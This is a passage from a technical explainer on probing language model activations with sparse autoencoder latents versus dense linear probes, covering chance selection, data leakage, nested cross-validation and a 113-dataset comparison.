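More labels help quickly. Each extra pair of texts multiplies the number of arrangements by almost four, so two more pairs bring the expected count for the million-latent SAE below one. Imperfect but impressive winners take longer to disappear. By a normal approximation, the best of 131,072 unrelated scores typically reaches these training AUCs:

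| Labeled texts | Best training AUC by luck |
|---|---|
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 1.00 |
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 0.76 |
| 500 positive, 500 negative | 0.58 |

Real latents are sparse, which makes perfect separation by chance much rarer. A latent can separate the 20 texts only if it is active on at least 10 of them, because texts on which it is zero are tied. In the SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for spam, an average token activates 408 of 16,384 latents, or 2.5%. If every latent were active on 2.5% of texts regardless of label, practically none would separate the classes. But about 42 would look promising because they were active on three or more texts of one class and none of the other. Pooling can make a latent's values less sparse, because a latent that is active on 2.5% of tokens is probably active somewhere in a long email. Its maximum over the email then behaves much more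 like a continuous score.

Real latents are also correlated, which doesn't change the expected number that score well by chance but makes them occur in groups. With 131,072 independent scores, the chance of at least one perfect separator is 76%. If the latents came in groups of ten identical copies, the chance would be 13%, but ten perfect separators would appear at once, and a researcher might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

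*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to avoid selecting latents by chance. For each latent, the method constructs a synthetic copy that adds no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain. It then fits one model on the latents and copies together and keeps a latent only if it is more important than its copy by a margin, which is set to limit the expected share of false discoveries. The practical version draws the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which probably fits poorly for latents that are zero on most texts, so the limit on false discoveries may not hold for them.

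### The dense probe's own freedom

A perfect training score is no more informative for a dense probe. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can always separate 100 points, even if both classes come from the same distribution, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in some special way. With the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, a dense probe can reproduce any of the $2^{20}$ possible labelings of 20 texts.

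An SAE probe on more than a few latents has nearly as much freedom. By a standard counting formula, a linear classifier on 16 continuous scores can reproduce 99.96% of the possible labelings of 20 points, even if the scores were chosen without using the labels. Sparse latents allow somewhat fewer labelings because many of their activations are tied at zero.

When both probes can fit the training texts perfectly, their performance on new texts depends on which of the many perfect fits each one learns. The dense probe's L2 penalty tends to spread weight across all dimensions, which suits a concept spread over many directions or missing from the dictionary. The selection step favors using a few latents, which suits a concept that has its own latents.

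### Choosing latents on all the data

When labeled texts are too scarce for a large test set, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the texts into, say, ten folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test fold. Ranking the latents once on all the texts and then cross-validating only the classifier leaks test data, because every test fold has already helped to choose the latents. A latent that separates all the texts in a set of 20 by luck will then have a cross-validated accuracy close to 100%, even if it does no better than chance on new texts.

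Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this effect on cancer data, which also had few examples and thousands of candidate inputs. One dataset had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumors, with activity levels for 2,000 genes. The other had 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 genes. Earlier researchers had reported that two or three genes could classify such samples with very few errors. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose three genes using all the samples, they also got low cross-validated errors, 6.5% for colon and 0% for leukemia. When they repeated the selection inside every fold, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%.

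They then shuffled the labels on the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could predict them except by luck. The flawed procedure still gave an average error near zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. The corrected procedure gave 40 to 45%, roughly the error expected from guessing with 40 tumor and 22 normal samples.

Setting aside a test set doesn't help if its samples were also used for selection. One earlier team chose genes using all the samples, then randomly split the samples into training and test sets 200 times. Its three-gene rule had an average test error of 10.7% for colon and 0% for leukemia, both lower than the corrected figures.

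Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same fault in brain imaging, where the candidates are voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), and called it "double dipping". To demonstrate it, they used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier appeared to identify what kind of object a person was looking at and what judgment they were making about it, each with over 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

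With independent selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the judgment and to about 75% for the kind of object. The flawed analysis had exaggerated a real effect and produced a false one that looked equally convincing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis with this flaw in 57 of them (42%), and 20 more gave too little detail to judge. They don't conclude that the main claims of all 57 are wrong, since some distortions may be small or affect only a side result.

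Selecting latents on all the data, including the test data, is riskier for SAE probes when there are fewer labels. With 1,000 labeled texts, the best of 131,072 latent scores would reach an AUC of only about 0.58 by chance, so the leak would have little effect on a comparison between probes that score above 0.9. With 20 or 100 texts, chance could account for the entire result.

### Nested selection

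The remedy is to treat selection as part of training and repeat it wherever training is repeated. For an SAE probe that also needs tuning, this takes two layers of cross-validation:

1. Compute and pool the SAE latents for every text. This uses no labels, so doing it once for all the texts is safe.
2. Divide the texts into outer folds. Keep texts with a common origin, such as several answers to one question, in the same fold.
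3. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining texts into inner folds.
4. For each inner fold and each combination of settings ($k$, penalty strength, and perhaps layer and SAE), score the latents on the inner training texts only, keep the top $k$, fit the classifier, and measure its AUC on the inner fold.
5. Take the settings with the best average inner AUC. Score the latents again on all the texts outside the outer fold, select the top $k$, and fit the classifier.
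6. Measure AUC on the outer fold, once.
7. Repeat from step 3 for every outer fold, and average the results.

The dense probe should go through the same folds and an equally thorough search. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of fits in the inner search as outer folds times inner folds times settings, so five outer folds, five inner folds and 25 settings require 625 fits. This is practical for logistic regressions on a few latents, and the language model runs only once per text.

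*RobustModelMaker* selects features once per outer fold, before the inner search. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) repeats the ranking inside every inner training set, as in step 4. Both keep the outer test data out of feature selection, so leakage doesn't inflate the final score. But selecting features before the inner search uses the inner validation data, which makes the inner scores too high. The search may then choose the wrong $k$ or too weak a penalty, so repeating the ranking is better when labels are few.

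Each outer fold usually produces a different list of latents. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of studies that predict Parkinson's disease, correctly concludes that this kind of cross-validation validates the selection procedure, not any particular list. To score one fixed list, a researcher needs texts that were not used to choose it.

SAE studies from 2026 use several methods to prevent test data from leaking. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) trains a classifier to detect invented text in a speech recognition model's output, and refits both the classifier and the scaling of the latents in each of five folds. The classifier receives every latent and selects among them through its weights, so there is no separate top-$k$ step to repeat. The study then averages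 the weights over the folds to pick latents for steering (altering them to change the model's output). A probe built on those latents would need new test data, because every fold contributed to the selection.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses 600 texts to choose one latent per class and to decide whether high or low values count as positive, then measures AUC on 1,200 others. A fixed split like this is simpler than nested folds and keeps test data out of selection just as well, but it requires enough labels for two separate sets.

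In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) had enough data, a million simulated events from a neutrino detector, to use different events at each stage. They trained SAEs on 75% of the events and used 10% to choose among them by reconstruction quality, without labels. They then ranked the latents for each concept on 7% and tested the top-ranked ones on another 6%. Their best latent, which responds to bright events with little noise, had an AUC of 0.91 on the test events.

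They warn that some of their 1,024 latents may seem strongly associated with a concept by chance, but their dataset is large enough to make this unlikely. Even with only 5,000 events in each class, the best of 1,024 unrelated scores would reach an AUC of about 0.52. The greater danger is a latent that tracks something correlated with the concept. When they compared only events matched on brightness, pulse counts and direction, the AUC of their best latent fell to 0.79. Nested selection would not have revealed this, because the same correlations hold in every fold.

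### Choosing settings by test score

Evaluation data can still leak into the results when researchers select latents on the training texts alone. This happens when they build several candidate sets on the training data, compare them on the validation data, and report the winner's score on those same validation data. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this leak from the fault that Ambroise and McLachlan described. For SAE probes, the candidates may differ in $k$, layer, width or L0. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged a mild form of this leak in their choice of settings.

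Choosing the best of several settings by test score inflates the reported AUC. Tillman and Mossing tested their harassment probes on 149 positive and 373 negative passages. With a test set of that size, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.015. If ten settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would exceed the true value by about 0.02 on average. Errors on the same test texts are usually correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8 the excess would be about 0.01 for ten settings and nearly 0.02 for a hundred. Selecting latents on the test texts can add far more, but this excess may still be as large as the gap between two good probes. It also grows with the number of settings tried, which usually favors the SAE probe.

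Tillman and Mossing describe only an 80/20 split into training and test data, so they may have compared settings by test AUC. Any effect on their results is probably small, at least from choosing the number of latents, because they found performance fairly insensitive to that number. Choosing among whole methods this way can have a larger effect. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* tested ten kinds of classifier on gene-expression data and describes the effect of reporting only the best one as drastic.

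A validation set lets researchers tune probes without using test data. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a post about classifying models' written reasoning, gives linear, attention and SAE probes 50 tuning trials each. It uses the validation set to choose both the best trial and the cut-off for a positive prediction, then keeps both fixed for the tests.

### Checks that expose these faults

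The simplest check for leaked test data is to shuffle the labels and run the whole pipeline again, including the selection step. An AUC well above 0.5, averaged over many shuffles, means that test data are leaking in. The shuffle must come before the selection, because if researchers choose latents with the true labels and shuffle only the labels given to the classifier, the AUC will fall to 0.5 even when the selection used the test texts. To detect leakage from tuning settings on the test data, they must also repeat the search over settings for each shuffle and record the best AUC.

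Shuffling can also show whether the top latent does better than chance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) computes the largest mean difference of any latent between two groups of texts, then does the same after each of 200 shuffles. The true maximum is 31.55. The shuffled maxima average 1.43, and 95% of them lie between 0.60 and 3.34. Comparing the true maximum with shuffled maxima accounts for the number of latents and the correlations between them. This tests the latent with the largest difference, but other latents can be compared with the same shuffled maxima. The latent that the study ranks first by a different score has a mean difference of 11.87, which is also well above their 95% range.

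**Control tasks.** A probe can pass a clean test by recognizing something other than the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure this in probes for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, in training and test texts alike. The only way to do well is to recognize the word and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

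| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes on the first layer of ELMo, the language model in this study, were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second but 5.4 points less selective.

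*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model just memorizes each word's tag. The objection is fair if the control score is meant to measure a probe's power in general, but it matters less if the control targets a particular shortcut that researchers already suspect.

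*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls in this narrower way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, separately within each fold. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

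For a spam probe, a comparable control would give each sender a random label and apply it to all of that sender's emails. The selection step must run again on the control labels, because an SAE may well have latents for particular names or phrases, and selection would pick these as readily as it picks latents for spam.

**Repeated splits and stability.** With few labels, the result from a single split can be good or bad by chance, so it is better to repeat the procedure over many splits and report the spread. The same runs show how stable the selected set is. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analyzing DNA and RNA sequences, draws 50 random pairs of non-overlapping half-samples, repeats its selection on each half, and records the fraction of the 100 runs that select each feature. If an SAE probe keeps 16 of 16,384 latents, random selection would pick a given latent in about 0.1% of runs,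 so one that appears in 60% of them is not there because of a few particular texts. *SeqMaestro* also records how often each cluster of similar features is selected, counting a cluster as selected whenever any member is. This is useful for SAEs because either of two nearly identical latents may be selected in a given run.

A latent that is stable across texts may not be stable across SAEs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. A counterpart of their best latent appeared in all four and passed their tests in three, but a latent for noisy events passed in only one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 SAE had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The paper measured importance by the damage from removing a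 latent, so the figure may not hold for latents selected with labels. It is still a reason to repeat the selection on a second SAE before treating the selected latents as a fact about the model.

### Probes trained on very few labels

Nested cross-validation fails with only two or three positive examples, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and many negatives (1,750 ordinary emails for detecting spam and 340 honest responses for detecting dishonest answers), then tested them on separate, balanced data.

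The chance calculation suggests why the extra negatives should help. With 16,384 independent continuous scores, these are the expected numbers that separate the training texts perfectly by luck:

| Positives | Same number of negatives | 1,750 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 19 |
| 2 | 5,461 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1,638 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 130 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | practically 0 |

The measured gains were largest when there were few positives. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The five best kinds include probes that don't use SAEs, so the benefit doesn't depend on selecting latents. A dense probe with 3,584 dimensions can fit any labeling of the emails even with 1,750 negatives, but the extra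 texts limit which solutions have small weights.

Tyagi and Heimersheim plot SAE probes and dense probes as separate curves but don't give a number for the gap between them. Their SAE probe is also a weak test of selection because it keeps 1,024 latents. With a single positive email and last-token pooling, only about 408 latents are active on that email. The top 1,024 would include most of these, whether they relate to spam or to that email's subject, along with hundreds that are inactive on it. The L1 penalty must then do most of the selection, based on one positive example.

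They also tried an SAE with about 262,000 latents, which did worse than the one with 16,384. This could be partly because more latents won by chance, but the larger SAE also had a lower L0, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width. In an additional experiment, they tuned the penalty by cross-validation on a separate pool of labeled texts, which they left out of their reported number of positives.

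A language model can also write more positive examples when there are few. Doubling the number of spam emails with synthetic ones raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally fell, although SAE probes kept improving. Synthetic emails reuse content from the originals, so they can leak test data unless every original comes from the training set, as it did here.

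Tillman and Mossing also varied the number of positives, but always used equally many negatives. With few labels, their best results mostly came from a "prompted" dense probe. They appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token. SAE probes with maximum pooling matched the prompted probe only when labels were plentiful. On movie reviews with few labels, those SAE probes did worse than an ordinary dense probe on the last token, which Tillman and Mossing attribute to the pooling.

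About 1,000 latents worked best at every training size, even when that was far more than the number of labeled texts. If SAE probes helped with few labels because they narrowed the choice to a handful of latents, fewer latents should have worked best when labels were scarce. Ten latents were competitive for harassment, but that was with the most training data, when chance winners are least likely.

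## Comparing SAE probes with dense probes on 113 datasets

The result of a comparison on a few tasks may depend heavily on which tasks the researchers picked, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets. They tested whether someone who already trains ordinary probes would get better classifiers by having SAE probes to choose from as well. In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they reported that SAE probes gave no consistent advantage. A few months earlier, the two lead authors had reported that SAE probes did help when labels were scarce or wrong.

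### Tasks and probes

Every task is a yes-or-no question about a text. Some are easy, such as whether the phrase "living room" appears. Others are hard for any probe, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Subhash and Josh say they wanted a wide range of hard tasks to avoid a streetlight effect, which means searching only where success is likely. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

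In the main experiments, all the probes use the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The baselines take the raw vector as input, and there are five kinds:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- PCA regression, which reduces the vector to at most 100 principal components and then fits a logistic regression without a penalty
- nearest neighbors, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
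- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

Logistic regression was the best dense probe on more datasets than any other method, so the main baseline for the SAE probe was an ordinary dense linear probe.

The SAE probes are logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, fitted on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference. The latents come from three SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, with widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million, which makes six SAE probes per dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues chose among ten settings for each kind of probe, SAE or baseline, such as ten penalty strengths for logistic regression. With more than 128 training examples, they held out a fifth to choose the setting. With fewer, they used cross-validation, except that with three or fewer they had to choose by AUC on the training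 examples themselves.

They picked the three SAEs and the two values of $k$ by average test AUC, which they acknowledge is a mild leak of test data. The leak favors the SAE probes, so it can't explain why those probes did worse than the dense probes. Width made almost no difference in that first comparison, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, so they used the highest L0 available at each width.

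*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports the same pattern for a new SAE design on the same 113 tasks. Among versions with 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents per token, the version with 320 gave the best probes in every setting, probably because an SAE with more active latents discards less of the activation vector. The original reason to expect a gain was instead that SAEs would isolate concepts.

### The "quiver of arrows" test

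Kantamneni and colleagues compare a practitioner who has only the baselines with one who also has SAE probes. They think of each method as an arrow in the practitioner's quiver. For each dataset, the test has four steps:

1. Train every baseline and measure its AUC on validation examples.
2. Take the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes, and again take whichever probe has the highest validation AUC.
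4. Record the test AUC of this second choice and subtract the first.

Write $B$ for the set of baselines, $S$ for the set of SAE probes, and $p^*_M$ for the probe in a set $M$ with the highest validation AUC. The result for one dataset is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B}\big).$$

If a baseline still has the highest validation AUC after step 3, $\Delta$ is zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, because the probe with the highest validation AUC may not do best on new examples. Here is an invented example with two datasets.

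| Probe | A: validation AUC | A: test AUC | B: validation AUC | B: test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PCA regression | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SAE probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On dataset A, a practitioner without the SAE probe chooses logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.90. With the SAE probe available, the practitioner chooses it because its validation AUC is 0.93, but its test AUC is only 0.87, so $\Delta = -0.03$. On dataset B, the SAE probe is actually better, but the practitioner keeps logistic regression because it has the higher validation AUC, so $\Delta = 0$. Having the SAE probe available lowers test AUC by an average of 0.015 over the two datasets.

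Comparing the best test scores instead would lead to the opposite conclusion. The best test AUC stays at 0.90 on A and rises from 0.78 to 0.81 on B, an average gain of 0.015. This comparison can never show a loss from adding the SAE probe, because adding an item to a list can't lower its maximum. No practitioner could obtain the gain, since it requires using the test labels to choose the probe.

Mistakes like the one on dataset A are easy to make. On a fifth of the 1,024 training examples, about 205, with balanced classes, an AUC near 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, as large as the SAE probe's lead. Having six SAE probes in the quiver also makes it more likely that one has a high validation AUC by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this may put SAE probes at a disadvantage. As a check, they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without the quiver, and the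 SAE probe still had the lower average test AUC.

### Results with plentiful, balanced data

In standard conditions, every probe had up to 1,024 training examples with balanced classes. An SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Since $\Delta$ is zero on the other 99 tasks, the SAE probes must have had a lower average test AUC on those 14 than the baselines they replaced.

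Kantamneni and colleagues also give scores for individual tasks. For 46 of them, these allow a direct comparison between logistic regression on the raw last-token activations and a probe on latents from an SAE with an L0 of 408. The SAE probe wins once, ties nine times to three decimal places, and loses 36 times. Its average deficit over the 46 tasks is 0.015. Some examples:

| Task | Logistic regression | SAE probe |
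|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Message is spam | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Headline is about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 |
| One sentence neither implies nor contradicts the other | 0.856 | 0.807 |
| Tweet is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 |
| Common-sense answer is true | 0.695 | 0.708 |

The SAE probe roughly matches the dense probe when the task amounts to spotting a phrase, and some of its largest deficits are on tasks that require comparing two sentences. On the same 46 tasks, a probe on a sparser SAE with an L0 of 68 trails the dense probe by 0.026 on average, which again shows that sparsity lowers performance.

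Logistic regression scores 0.99 or more on 21 of the 46 tasks, so an SAE probe could hardly improve on it there. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do worse than dense probes when data were plentiful. They hoped that a probe with only a few meaningful inputs would do better when a dense probe was hard to learn.

### Scarce labels, unbalanced classes and wrong labels

To test the effect of scarce data, they trained probes with 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size.

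At the smallest sizes, many probes had a perfect validation AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favor of the SAE probes, taking the narrowest SAE first and then the larger $k$. SAE probes were therefore usually chosen at these sizes, but the tie-breaking did not raise their test scores. In effect, the test directly compared an SAE probe with the baseline the practitioner would otherwise have used. The SAE probe still had no average advantage, which is stronger evidence against it than if the practitioner had rarely chosen it.

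For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and kept the same share in the test set. The practitioner chose SAE probes more often at the extremes, but again without an average gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that positives may be rarer than 5% in safety monitoring. In their own spam experiments, the share was as low as 0.06%.

To test the effect of label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels and evaluated the probes on clean ones. The validation labels were noisy too, so they dropped the quiver test and compared logistic regression with a probe on 128 latents of the narrowest SAE. The SAE probe had the higher test AUC on many datasets but no advantage on average.

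Randomly flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the labels multiplies the latents' expected mean differences by $1-2\rho$ without shrinking the sampling error. The expected ranking stays the same, which was a reason to expect better results, but $n$ noisy examples rank the latents only about as reliably as $n(1-2\rho)^2$ clean ones. With 1,024 examples and 40% of the labels flipped, that is about 41 clean examples. Random label noise is therefore much like having less data, and there is little reason to expect a method that doesn't help when data is scarce to help when labels are noisy.

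Kantamneni and colleagues repeated these experiments on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE with about 128,000 latents. SAE probes again gave no improvement on average, although their advantage on a few datasets was clearer than on any dataset with Gemma. The Llama SAE had an L0 of only 55, a poor choice for probing according to the Gemma results, so a less sparse SAE might have done better. On the 46 Gemma tasks, though, raising L0 from 68 to 408 recovered only 0.011 of the 0.026 deficit.

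A further experiment, on test data of a different kind from the training data, also went against SAE probes more often than not.

### Newer SAE designs

If flaws in early SAEs caused the gap, better SAEs should narrow it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. They used SAEs with about 16,000 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model. For each design, they chose the L0 with the best average test AUC. Newer designs did slightly better at $k = 16$, but the trend was not statistically significant and explained little of the variation in the results. There were also hints of a slight improvement in the harder conditions.

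*Shaped SAEs* extends the comparison to the matched-filter SAE, a design from 2026. This design scores each latent by how well the activation vector lines up with that latent's direction, after correcting for how often directions vary together in the data. On the tasks of SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues), it outperforms the available SAEs at both layers tested, but on the 113 datasets it improves on them only marginally.

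But dictionaries may still be improving even when probe scores stay flat. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines SAEs trained on synthetic data, for which the true features are known. For almost every SAE, probes on 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 when the SAE contained the feature being probed. Yet the SAEs' scores for matching the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. At $k = 16$, then, a classifier can make up for a mediocre dictionary by combining several imperfect latents. The 113 real tasks are harder than the synthetic ones, so probe scores have more room to differ between SAEs, but a probe on 16 or 128 latents may still hide improvements in individual latents.

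### How an earlier positive result disappeared

The two lead authors first reported on SAE probes in a post from a two-week research sprint, which covered more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When 30% of the labels were flipped, SAE probes beat the baselines on about 40% of datasets, and at higher noise levels they did so on more than 60%. The post concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

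SAE probes had a win rate of 27%, which does not mean they were better on average. The post acknowledged that baselines won more often, and that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. The argument for SAE probes was that a practitioner could use them on the datasets that suited them and a baseline on the rest. That works only if the practitioner can tell in advance which datasets suit SAE probes.

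The quiver test was designed to check this, and it removed the advantage. Subhash and Josh recall being excited about wins on very noisy datasets. When they then chose between the probes by validation AUC instead of taking the higher test AUC, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the wins had probably been luck.

Noisy labels make this choice especially difficult. With balanced classes and a fraction $\rho$ of the validation labels flipped at random, a probe whose true AUC is $A$ has an expected validation AUC of

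$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\left(A - \tfrac12\right).$$

At $\rho = 0.3$, a real AUC difference of 0.05 between two probes shrinks to 0.02. The expected validation AUC of any probe is then at most 0.70, and on 205 balanced examples, an AUC in that range has a standard error of nearly 0.04, about twice the 0.02 difference. A practitioner would therefore have the most trouble knowing when to use SAE probes in the conditions where they had looked most useful.

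The post's small test sets also made lucky wins more likely. It used 300 test examples per dataset, and at that size an AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.026. The later study's test sets were more than six times as large on average.

Choosing by validation AUC can't be the whole explanation. The study's final experiment on label noise doesn't use the quiver, and it still found no average gain, whereas the post had reported frequent wins by large margins at high noise. The post used an L2 penalty and the top 100 latents of a million-latent SAE, chosen because it beat the baselines on test AUC most often. The later experiment used an L1 penalty and 128 latents of the 16,000-latent SAE, on nearly twice as many datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't report the effect of each change separately, so it's unclear how much of the original advantage came from the SAE, the penalty or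 the datasets.

The quiver test also removed an advantage that the post had given the baselines. In its experiments on scarce labels, the post had compared the SAE probes with whichever of the five baselines had the highest test AUC, which made the baselines look better than a practitioner could have achieved with them.

In two other experiments, one on pooling latents over all tokens and one on finding faults in datasets, stronger baselines removed much or all of the apparent gain. Subhash and Josh describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept fading once they tried hard to find a good baseline. They add that they had really wanted SAEs to win, so a bias against SAEs is unlikely to explain the negative result.

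### Whether an ideal SAE would have won

In a comment on Subhash and Josh's post, Demian Till imagined an SAE that has found every basic feature of the model. Besides the point that a complex concept may need more latents than the probe is allowed, Till gave two reasons why probes on even this SAE might do worse than dense probes.

The study used the same layer for every task, which may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage. Layer 20 was best for the baselines on average, but the model may represent some concepts in a few features at a different layer. An SAE probe limited to a few latents would then fail at layer 20, while a dense probe could still do fairly well by combining many weakly related features. The model may also not represent some concepts linearly at any layer. Till doubted, for example, that a model tracks whether one half of a prompt follows from the other unless asked to.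 Baselines could still use weakly related features in such cases, or build better ones with nonlinear methods.

Till proposed a fairer test, with every method at each of several layers in the quiver. Neel Nanda, the study's senior author, replied that he would be surprised if this made a big difference, though he agreed that it could in principle and that a fixed layer somewhat favors the baselines. No experiment in that exchange settled the question. The point about nonlinear methods seems weaker, because logistic regression, which is linear, was most often the strongest baseline. But the point about weakly related features fully applies to logistic regression.

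Till also questioned how much the result matters. He thinks the main use of SAEs is to find mechanisms inside a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, whereas a probe needs labeled examples of a known concept. Nanda accepted that the results are not very important to someone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, but he had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly and took the results as evidence against that. One possible explanation is that SAEs faithfully capture the model's own concepts, but those concepts are not the ones people want to detect, such as spam.

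Sam Marks made a similar argument about sparse probing in general. Even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to generalize much better than dense ones. He thinks such experiments test the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts from a reasonable set. That claim is about classification and could be false however good the SAE is.

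### The dictionary or the selection step

These objections do not change the study's practical conclusion. Someone who already has labeled examples, a dense probe and a validation set should not expect adding SAE probes of this kind to improve their classifiers, on average over tasks like these. The conclusion applies only to the method tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that positive results from other studies need not contradict it, since those studies differ in the latents, the classifier and the baseline as well as in pooling.

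We can't tell from the comparison why the SAE probes scored below the dense probes, because several causes would produce the same result. On a task such as recognizing paraphrases, the dictionary may lack the right latents, the selection step may miss them, or the concept may need more latents than the probe is allowed. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the dictionary and $k$ widely, but their main results all depend on one scoring rule, the raw mean difference, which is least reliable when $k$ is small.

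In the earlier post, SAE probes tended to do better relative to the baselines on datasets where a single latent could do the task well. This suggests that success depends on whether the SAE has a latent for the concept. It is weak evidence about what the dictionary contains, though, because the search for a single latent also relied on labels, and a latent that the search missed would look the same as one that doesn't exist.

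Synthetic data make it easier to see how much of the loss comes from the SAE itself. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from known features and tests how well probes detect when each feature is active. Logistic regression on the activations achieves an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reaches about 0.88. Each target is a basic feature, so Till's objection about composite concepts doesn't apply, and an ideal SAE should score close to perfect. The paper attributes the gap to a limitation of current SAEs. A similar limitation in Gemma's SAEs could account for some of the losses on the 113 real tasks, but nobody can measure how much without a list of the true features for those tasks.

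## Pooling over tokens and giving the baseline the same advantage

In the 113-dataset comparison, both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text. Two other studies reported gains for SAE probes that used every token. These gains could come from the SAE or from access to more of the text, depending on whether the dense probe also had a good way to use the other tokens.

### Four ways to pool

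Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and write $x_{t,j}$ for the $j$-th number in $x_t$. The common choices are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{last token:} &\quad x_n \\
\text{mean:} &\quad \tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_t x_t \\
\text{maximum:} &\quad \max_t x_{t,j} \ \text{ for each } j \\
\text{attention:} &\quad \textstyle\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}
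\end{aligned}
$$

The first three also work on latents, with $z_t$ in place of $x_t$.

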